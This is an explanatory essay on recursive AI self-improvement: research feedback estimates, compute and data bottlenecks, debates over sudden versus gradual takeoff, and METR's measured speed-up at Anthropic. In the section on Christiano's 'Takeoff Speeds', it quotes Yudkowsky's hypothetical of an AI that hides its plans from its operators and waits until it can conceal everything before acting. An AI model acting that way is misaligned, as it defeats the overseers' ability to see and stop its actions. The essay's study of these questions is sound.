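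The experiment still matters for the estimates of r because those estimates come from research that people did. Cunningham and colleagues assume that an extra unit of AI research faces the same difficulties as an extra unit of human research. If AI exhausts the easy ideas and then gets stuck, its r could be well below the human figure.

### Measurements that could change the answer

Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call their calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and describe it as a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

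AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. Outsiders have poor estimates of the computation used to train models since 2024, so it is hard for them to tell whether algorithms have been improving threefold or tenfold a year. That difference alone could reverse the conclusion, as the table of thresholds shows. The breakdown of research spending that Chan and colleagues want companies to report would improve the estimate of r and show whether spending on AI researchers is anywhere near half the budget.

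The hardest term to measure is how much research output changes as AI models become more capable, and surveys are a poor way to measure it. A company could instead randomly assign some teams to its newest model and others to the previous one, then compare how much research each group completes.

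## Whether computing power, experiments or people would hold the process back

A company with a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and tests take chips, data and time. Suppose AI makes 90% of research work 100 times faster and does nothing for the other 10%. A project that used to take 100 days would still need 10 days for the part AI can't speed up, plus 0.9 days for the rest, so research as a whole would go only about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times as fast, which is the limit in Thorstad's version of this argument. Computer scientists call the principle Amdahl's law.

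The example assumes that the slow part stays the same size. If AI later speeds up 99% of the work instead of 90%, the project takes two days and research goes 50 times as fast. So a bottleneck limits progress only while the input stays scarce and nothing else can replace it. People argue most about one input, the computing power for experiments.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

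The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company will use σ% more computing power per researcher.

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company with enough researchers can manage with little computing power, perhaps because the researchers design their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. Extra researchers then help less and less, and the fixed amount of computing power caps the pace of research. At 0, neither input can replace the other, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without wheels.

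Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the ceiling if the two inputs mattered equally at the start. The middle column below applies the same formula to a company that gets 1,000 times as many researchers and no new chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up from 1,000 times as many researchers | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
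| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |

Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, no number of AI researchers could make it much more than six times as fast. But manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu looked at AI companies directly. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They compared changes in the relative cost of staff and computing with changes in how much research computing power each company used per employee.

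One version of the model treats raw computing power as the input. Over the period, computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending. This happens when the cheaper input is a good substitute for the other, and the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58.

The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing and a shrinking share on wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate in this version is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers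 are useless without more large experiments.

If computing power and research labor are substitutes, software progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple model. Whitfill and Wu find that if they are complements and hardware is fixed, software progress explodes only if each discovery makes the next one easier. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

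The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, but the second version is supposed to measure how much that number matters. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

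The first estimate is also fragile. Using only the years from 2020 lowers it to 1.49, and calculating computing prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

### What companies spend on experiments

AI companies' budgets suggest that experiments matter a lot. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only 9.6% of this went on final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent 22.6% and 12.3% on final runs. These are rough estimates of spending rather than calculations performed, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

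Even the *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, projects that a leading company will use 35% of its computing power for experiments and only 5–10% to run its AI researchers.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that computing power makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending and staff the other third. If σ is 1, there is no ceiling, but extra researchers count only in proportion to their third of the budget, so r has to be divided by three. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. Dividing by three gives 0.4 to 0.63, which is below 1, so progress would slow down. Even a fairly mild dependence on experiments could therefore prevent acceleration on fixed hardware.

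Like the earlier method based on company accounts, the calculation works only if the company spends its money sensibly. It also extrapolates from OpenAI's present mix of staff and chips to one with thousands of times as many researchers.

### Gains that appear only in large training runs

If a new method works equally well at every model size, researchers can test it on a small model, using little computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that the most important methods have not worked equally well at every size. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out where the gain came from.

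Researchers took a small modern language model, swapped its newer components for older ones, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which today's language models use, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. With estimates from other studies for data and other improvements added, the total reduction was still less than a factor of 100.

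Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers. DeepMind's 2022 rule for balancing model size against the amount of text multiplies efficiency by another 3.7, again mostly in large runs. These two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain that the researchers can explain, counted in doublings.

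One discovery can therefore look like many years of progress. Suppose a company adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then kept building larger models without changing its algorithms again. Each new model would look more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM trained on the same budget. Part of the measured growth in algorithmic efficiency may therefore come from growth in hardware. If so, the usual estimates of r are too high for a company whose hardware stays fixed.

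Davidson has similarly lowered his own estimate. Each increase in hardware may have given researchers new easy ideas that only worked at that scale. OpenAI measured efficiency in image recognition at a fixed level of performance and found that it doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch AI estimated nine months.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes research that points to the same conclusion. In that research, the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

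Fixed hardware might not end progress, for two reasons. First, Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the factor of 352 rests on a very long extrapolation, and their study leaves out newer methods such as training models to reason at length. Second, a company that stopped buying chips would keep the enormous number it already had. It could still look for algorithms that work at that scale, but it would lose the gains that come from moving to a larger scale.

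### Smaller experiments and cheaper ones

Forethought replies that abundant AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, optimise the code for each run, and learn more from small models.

Researchers can sometimes tell which method will win in a large training run by comparing several small ones. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, needed only tiny models to see the Transformer's advantage grow with size. But small runs can also mislead. In 2020 an influential study of how to scale language models recommended too little training data, partly because its models were small. DeepMind corrected the mistake two years later, using larger experiments.

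Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If training a model to a given level takes half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many such experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. Doubling both inputs doubles total research effort whatever σ is, so the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1. This seems to be the best answer to the claim that fixed hardware must stop the process.

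Savings in computing power allow more experiments only if researchers can keep experimenting on models of the same capability. A company that uses its savings to train more capable models will want to experiment on more capable models too, so the number of experiments it can run at close to the scale of its largest training run stays the same. To run more experiments at that scale, it would have to stop enlarging its best model for a while, and it might end up with a huge number of AI researchers who were no cleverer than before.

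Forethought points out that large experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because the biggest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This would be strong evidence against a bottleneck if all that progress had come from new ideas. If much of it came from the larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the rate of new discoveries may have fallen without anyone noticing.

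Forethought also objects that economists' estimates of σ concern adding workers, not making them cleverer. In a survey it cites, eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as its best people instead of its median ones. Their median answer was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the objection is reasonable, because a better idea can make an experiment unnecessary in a way that an extra worker can't.

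Forethought concludes that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages, but might after efficiency had risen by a few orders of magnitude. It estimates a 10–40% chance that effective computing power for training would rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. A smaller explosion would be more likely.

Ho and Whitfill think further arguments of this kind will add little, and that somebody should run experiments. A company could give randomly chosen research teams different computing budgets and compare what they discover. Researchers could also test how often methods that work in small runs also work in large ones. This second test is hard to do properly outside the leading companies, because it eventually requires a training run as large as theirs. As a cheap alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers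 how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Revenue that buys more hardware

The supply of hardware can grow as AI improves, because more capable AI can earn more money to buy chips, which help to produce still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose, for illustration, that the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and would die out without other contributions. If buying more training computation and data adds 0.3, and buying more computing power for research adds 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

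Part of this loop is already happening. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money AI companies spend comes from investors, not customers. The loop can therefore start before revenue arrives, and stop if investors lose confidence.

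This loop, like Forethought's hardware loops, is slower than a loop through software. One company can expand quickly by renting existing chips, as Anthropic and Google have from SpaceX, but the industry as a whole has to wait for new chips.

A shortage of computing power would prevent a sudden acceleration, but AI would go on improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even if nothing else could substitute for computing power, research could continue to grow at roughly that pace.

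### Whether data would run short

Data would hold the process back only if AI systems needed more good training data than they or anyone else could produce. Ho and Whitfill say a software-driven explosion would look less likely if most past progress turned out to have come from better data. But they add that AI could help make the data by filtering out poor text, checking answers and writing new problems.

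Nobody knows how much past progress came from data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which one new dataset reportedly made training ten times as efficient, though most older collections of web text differed by no more than a factor of three. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data.

A company that is behind can train on the output of a better model. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. The leading company has no better model to copy, so it has to create new data or collect it from the world. Data is easier to get for work that a computer can check, so a shortage of data seems more likely to hold back AI's usefulness in the wider economy than its ability to improve algorithms.

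### Whether people would remain necessary

Human judgement would be a bottleneck if research still needed people for some step that they could not do much faster. The usual candidate is research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. The evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collect is mixed. In a 2025 study by Si and colleagues, AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with human ones, but ratings do not establish whether the ideas work. Trehan and Chopra found in 2026 that models were weak at both taste and carrying out research.

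*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the share of research tasks that only people can do as shrinking by μ% for each 1% improvement in AI. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude from indirect evidence that tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

A simple version shows how quickly that would have to happen. If AI does its own tasks almost instantly, research goes only as fast as a fixed number of people can do the rest. Halving the human share then doubles the pace, and progress accelerates if μ multiplied by r is greater than 1. With an r of 1.2, the human share has to fall by at least 44% every time software doubles in efficiency. If people start with 10% of the work, their share must fall to about 0.6% by the time software is 32 times as efficient. That rate would be hard to sustain,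 because the last tasks left to people are presumably the hardest to automate.

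## Whether the change would be sudden or gradual

A feedback loop can get past every bottleneck and still produce only gradual change. In the version of Bostrom's formula with constant recalcitrance, machines end up doing nearly all the work of improving themselves, and growth settles at 10% a year. So people can agree that AI will help to build better AI and still disagree about whether the change would be sudden.

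### Three meanings of "sudden"

"Sudden" can mean a jump in capability, in which one new system is far better than past progress would suggest. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If chess programs usually gain 50 rating points a year and a new one gains 500, the jump equals ten years of progress. Large jumps are extremely rare in technology generally, and AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for expecting one in AI convincing, though it treats the question as open.

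How big a jump looks also depends on the measure. If a system that fails once in 10,000 tasks replaces one that fails once in 100, the average run between failures becomes a hundred times as long, while the success rate rises only from 99% to 99.99%. Ord points out that the average run could become infinite, which would just mean that the system never failed at tasks of that kind.

"Sudden" can also mean that little time passes between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is how Bostrom measures a takeoff, according to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*. This could happen without a jump, for example through fifty small improvements in fifty weeks. The transition could also be slow despite a jump, if twenty years of slow progress followed it.

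Finally, a change can seem sudden to outsiders only because they notice it late. If a company's best model doubles its score on some open-ended measure every month, but the company releases a model only every six months, its customers see a 64-fold gain all at once, while its researchers see six separate doublings.

People also judge suddenness on different timescales. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* observes that world output over the last 10,000 years roughly fits a single accelerating curve. Yet the industrial revolution looks sudden on a graph of the whole period, even though it took generations for the people living through it.

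### Many small innovations in many places

Robin Hanson's main objection to Yudkowsky, in 2008 and since, is that progress comes mostly from many small improvements, which different groups find and then copy or buy from one another. A project that discovers a better way to improve its own software still needs thousands of other improvements that it didn't discover. To outpace everyone else, it would have to gain more from improving itself than all its rivals gain from trading with one another.

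Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, which is a feedback loop. The tools were excellent, but the team did not get far ahead of the rest of the industry. Other companies took up the team's ideas and developed them further.

Yudkowsky replied that tools of this kind leave the brain unchanged. That gives a reason why Engelbart's self-improvement loop was weak, but it doesn't show that a stronger loop would stay inside one project.

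The recent history of language models supports only half of Hanson's view. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain they could explain to two changes, including the switch to the Transformer, so the gains were not all small. But Google researchers published the Transformer, and every competitor could use it. A company that kept such a discovery secret might get further ahead, but how long its lead lasted would depend on how easily rivals could rediscover it.

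Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that this looks less likely now, because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. Hanson's economic argument doesn't depend on uploads, but it is about whether one system would advance much faster than the rest, and the whole industry could still speed up together.

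### Weaker versions first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano revived the gradual view in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would be almost as useful, so it would already be transforming the economy and military power. The incredibly capable AI would therefore arrive in a world that was changing very fast.

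Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo says that Christiano's version is still much faster than any mainstream view.

In a passage that *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, which the world economy has never done.

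But a four-year doubling of world output would resume an acceleration that lasted for most of two thousand years and ended in the 1970s. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the one after it took longer.

A smooth curve can fail the test, so failing it doesn't prove there was a jump. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* questions whether AI would show up in world output well before it became superintelligent. A reply to the post, apparently by Christiano, gives a simple model in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI had gone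 from producing almost nothing to matching people, which nearly doubled the total. Some ordinary growth would make that more than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. In the previous four years, AI added an eighth to world output on top of ordinary growth. Output did not double in that time, so the takeoff counts as fast, although AI output grew at the same percentage rate throughout. The same reply raises the estimated chance of a fast takeoff, by this test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

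Yudkowsky rejected the inference from "slightly worse" to "almost as useful" when he discussed the post with Christiano in 2021. He argued that a technology can contain 95% of the ideas of a later one and have far less than 95% of its effect. His example was an AI with plans that its operators would stop. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would wait to act until it could hide everything, so the operators would see no intermediate case.

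He also expected world output to keep growing by about 5% a year until a superintelligence abruptly ended the world as we know it. He thought regulators and bureaucracies would stop weaker AI from having much effect before then. For example, he said people could already design a vaccine in a day, and nearly all the delay came after the design was done.

Christiano's argument is strong where usefulness rises steadily with capability and many companies are competing to sell it. A coding assistant that is slightly worse than the best one is still worth using. The argument is weaker where a task is all or nothing, as Yudkowsky designed his example to be. It also depends on the weaker systems staying in use long enough to change the economy. If each system is obsolete within months, there may be no time for a four-year doubling, even if every system is only slightly better than the last.

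### Christiano's answer to the argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's best precedent for a sudden leap is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains differ only modestly, yet humans have travelled to the Moon. If usefulness rose steadily with capability, you might expect chimpanzees to manage a small part of a space programme, but they can't manage any of it.

Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and chimpanzees are good at both. The ability to develop technology was a side effect until human ancestors came under selection for something close to it, and then it improved quickly. Side effects often change abruptly. AI developers, however, aim directly at usefulness, so they should make these gains gradually.

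According to a comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, evolution favoured whatever raised fitness immediately, which culture did not do at first. Developers want useful systems, and an ability to accumulate knowledge is useful, so they have a reason to pursue it from the start. Ngo calls this the "changing selection pressures argument". It depends partly on whether developers would find every simple but powerful change as soon as it became available.

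Yudkowsky thinks this misses what the precedent shows. Evolution changed relatively few genes and produced a brain that could do nuclear physics, which no ancestor had needed. So a small change in design can produce a wide range of abilities at once. Even developers who aim at usefulness might work for years before finding such a change in AI.

Christiano's answer explains why chimpanzees are a poor guide to how useful a nearly human AI would be, but it can't rule out an undiscovered change of the kind Yudkowsky describes. His argument is also weaker for differences between people, as he accepted when a reader asked about the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the usual size. By then, selection had been acting on something closer to technological ability, yet people's abilities still differed greatly.

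*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* builds on the objection from culture to give another reason why the sudden human advance may not recur with AI. Other animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, and humans advanced rapidly once they could pass on what they learned. Developers already keep what a model has learned for as long as they like and can use its output to train the next one, so AI training has no similar loss to eliminate.

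### The speed of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for gradual change in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most tasks, would have no immediate impact on the world. They think no threshold of capability has special significance, and that even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen declared that AGI had arrived when OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, but the economy changed little afterward.

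One argument for gradual change is that more capable AI affects the economy only as fast as people adopt it. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to train its staff, connect the model to its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories around the new source of power.

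Narayanan and Kapoor also reject comparisons between AGI and nuclear weapons, which they say reliably lead to wrong predictions. An atomic bomb has its effect when it explodes, whereas a model has most of its effect when organisations change how they work.

Slow adoption is a good argument against sudden change in the economy, but a much weaker one against sudden change in AI research, where only the AI company itself has to adopt the new model. It can use the model in its own research on the day training finishes, without waiting for hospitals or factories. Slow adoption elsewhere would still hold back parts of the process, because the company would earn less money to spend on chips, and would learn less about medicine if hospitals rarely used its models.

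Slow adoption also makes a fast takeoff more likely by Christiano's test. If organisations take decades to use each new model well, economic output will not double in four years before much more capable AI arrives. Yudkowsky relies on the same slow adoption to predict a sudden end to ordinary life. The effect of slow adoption therefore depends on whether AI systems could eventually act without waiting for organisations to adopt them.

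### Why infinity needs ever shorter generations

Most of the equations used to model an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous. A real self-improvement loop moves in steps, because each AI system has to produce a successor before that successor can help build the next one. Ord compares this with audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart.

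Let A_n be capability after n trips around the loop, and let T_n be the generation time, the time that trip number n takes. Each trip adds an amount that depends on the capability already reached:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

However steeply f rises, capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many trips fit in before then. Ord proves that it does so if, and only if, two conditions hold:

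- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total (the "Zeno condition").
- The gains add up to infinity (the "boundlessness condition").

An infinite number of generations can fit into a finite time only if the generation time shrinks fast enough. If it halves with each generation, like the time between doublings in Chalmers's speed explosion, the total is finite. If generation n takes 1/n years, the generation time still approaches zero, but the first thousand generations take about 7.5 years, the first million take about 14, and the total grows without limit.

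Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a loop in which each trip multiplies A by 2^A, with generation times of 1/n. Despite that growth, A doesn't reach infinity by any date. In another loop, trip number n adds only 1/n but takes 1/n^1.01. That loop does reach infinity, though it takes about a century if the first trip takes a year. Reaching infinity depends almost entirely on shortening the time each trip takes, and the gain per trip doesn't have to grow.

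Suppose each new model is twice as capable as the last. The first takes five months to produce, and each later one takes 20% less time than its predecessor. If there is no limit to how short that time can get, the whole infinite series of models takes only 25 months. Now suppose that a training run, and so a generation, can never take less than one month.

| Models completed | Capability | Months taken with no minimum | Months taken with a one-month minimum |
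|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 8 | 256 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 23.3 | 24.8 |
| 20 | 1 million | 24.7 | 32.8 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 25.0 | 52.8 |

The two versions are identical for the first eight models. After that, in the version with no minimum, twenty training runs must fit into less than nine days to get from the twentieth model to the fortieth. The other version settles into one doubling a month, which is only exponential growth but still multiplies capability by 4,096 every year.

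Growth can also stay faster than exponential with a minimum generation time, if each model brings a bigger percentage gain than the last. Suppose each loop takes exactly a month and adds 0.1 × A², starting from A = 1. If growth were continuous, A would reach infinity after ten months. With monthly steps, A is only 6.1 by then. It reaches about 16,000 after 15 months, and during the 17th month it passes ten trillion, which is Forethought's estimate of the room for improvement in software.

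This second loop grows faster than exponentially but doesn't become infinite in finite time, a class of growth that Ord thinks researchers have neglected. The class doesn't appear in the standard equation, dA/dt = A^p, because all growth faster than exponential there reaches infinity in finite time. More general continuous equations allow it only in a narrow band. If each step of the loop takes at least some minimum time, all growth faster than exponential belongs to this class.

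The length of each step also explains why doubling times can mislead. In the monthly loop, the doubling time shrinks towards zero because each month eventually brings many doublings. An observer who saw only the doubling times might predict that capability would become infinite on a fixed date, but each generation still takes a month. Ord gives the example of monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If this pattern continued for a year, capability would rise about 310-fold, but it would never reach infinity on any date.

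Some self-improvement loops are much faster than a training run. An agent can redesign its own instructions and tools in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. At the slow end, developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades.

He therefore finds a sequence of phases plausible. Research at first grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of it, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually capability levels off near some ceiling.

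Progress that never becomes infinite could still be too fast to call gradual. Ord says even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the progress curve, would fit a decade of human progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

His result also means that measuring whether the elasticity is above 1 today gives only modest evidence of whether an explosion will continue, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the loop behaves at every later level.

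### A reproduction number for improvements

During an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many people each patient infects on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements to AI:

R = χa / σ

Here, a measures how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives evaluation, training and release in a successor. Further progress gets harder at rate σ. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effects die away if R is below 1.

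Suppose that a 1% improvement could make later research 3% more productive, that half of this potential gain survives, and that the same improvement makes further progress 2% harder. Then R is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. If the company gets better at checking and using what its models discover, so that 80% survives, R rises to 1.2 and the loop crosses the threshold, even though the model is no more intelligent.

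Burtsev therefore places the start of self-amplifying improvement at a stability boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence, so a system far below human level could cross it and a very capable one might never. Rapid progress is poor evidence that the loop has crossed the boundary, because extra money or staff can speed up progress without changing R. In the simplest version of the model, they speed up the gains and the growing difficulty equally.

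The transition at R = 1 is smooth, because improvements amplify at a rate barely above zero when R is just above 1. The length of a development cycle then limits how fast they can amplify, however much research a company does. With R at 1.1 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an extra improvement grows by at most 10% a cycle, so it takes more than three and a half years to double. With R at 2, it could double every six months.

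Burtsev simulates the effects of different strengths of feedback. Capability runs from 0 today to a limit of 1, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives in 2050, a date he chose to fit surveys of experts. The values of R in this table follow from his formula.

| Recursive gain, a | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
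|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, the loop never crosses the boundary, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back before AGI arrives. The brief period above 1 helps cut decades from the wait, but it would be hard to recognise as a takeoff at the time.

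Burtsev chose the gains to produce different patterns, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly, so the results are not forecasts. Burtsev starts the two most dramatic cases with R well above 1, which assumes that AI research is amplifying itself today. R always falls eventually because the model has a fixed limit, although Burtsev allows that a scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another burst.

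The model also shows how takeoff could be fast even if Hanson is right about how innovation spreads. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each also gains 0.5 from the other's. Neither company's loop could sustain itself alone, but together they have an R of 1.2. In Burtsev's simulations, a group of companies that shares discoveries freely gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for companies that mostly keep them secret. Those figures also depend on invented inputs, but they illustrate that progress could be fast without one project getting far ahead, two possibilities that the 2008 debate tended to treat as one.

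### How smooth progress can have abrupt effects

Suppose an AI agent has to complete 20 steps correctly to finish an experiment. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes about 12% of experiments. At 99%, it finishes 82%, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%. The agent's accuracy on each step could improve gradually over several years, but a research manager would find the agent useless for most of that time and then, fairly quickly, able to run experiments alone.

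Price can have a similar effect. If an AI system can do a job as well as a person but costs 10% more, a company may not use it for that kind of job at all. If the system's cost then falls by 20%, the company may use it for every job of that kind. The Chicago Pile also crossed its threshold through a small change in one number, and the observers noticed only when the readings kept climbing.

These examples don't require a jump in the underlying technology, so the rarity of such jumps doesn't rule out an abrupt change in what AI can do. Abrupt changes of this kind are easier to anticipate, because someone who tracked the accuracy of each step could have seen them coming. The company that trains the model is much better placed to track that accuracy than anyone outside it.

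Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and later training on problems that a computer can check. If a company's generation time fell from six months to one, outsiders would learn that its research loop had sped up even if it had not released a new model.

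## What has been measured so far

Finding out whether AI is speeding up its own development requires comparing how fast a company's models improve now with how fast they improved before, then working out how much of the difference AI caused. The companies hold most of the data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR's researchers examine a large part of its data, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

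According to METR's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, figures on staff and training computation, internal surveys, counts of code and spending on running AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

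### The pace at Anthropic

METR's main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the past year's progress would have taken about two years at the old pace.

METR also gives a broader judgement, which draws on evidence it could not publish. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

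The estimates depend heavily on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it adds newer, unreleased models. Three of these, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz grants in thezvi that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate.

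A few models can change a trend like this a lot. Anthropic had earlier fitted a straight line to eight of its models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored about one point above the line, within the margin of error. Three more strong models in a row make luck a less likely explanation, but they come from the same company within a few months of one another.

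METR says the true speed-up could be smaller because the index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It could also be larger, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world effects grew, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary.

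The result surprised many of the people best placed to predict it. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations produced the result. Members of the team still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

### What the public can't check

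METR gave Anthropic an assessment of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed material.

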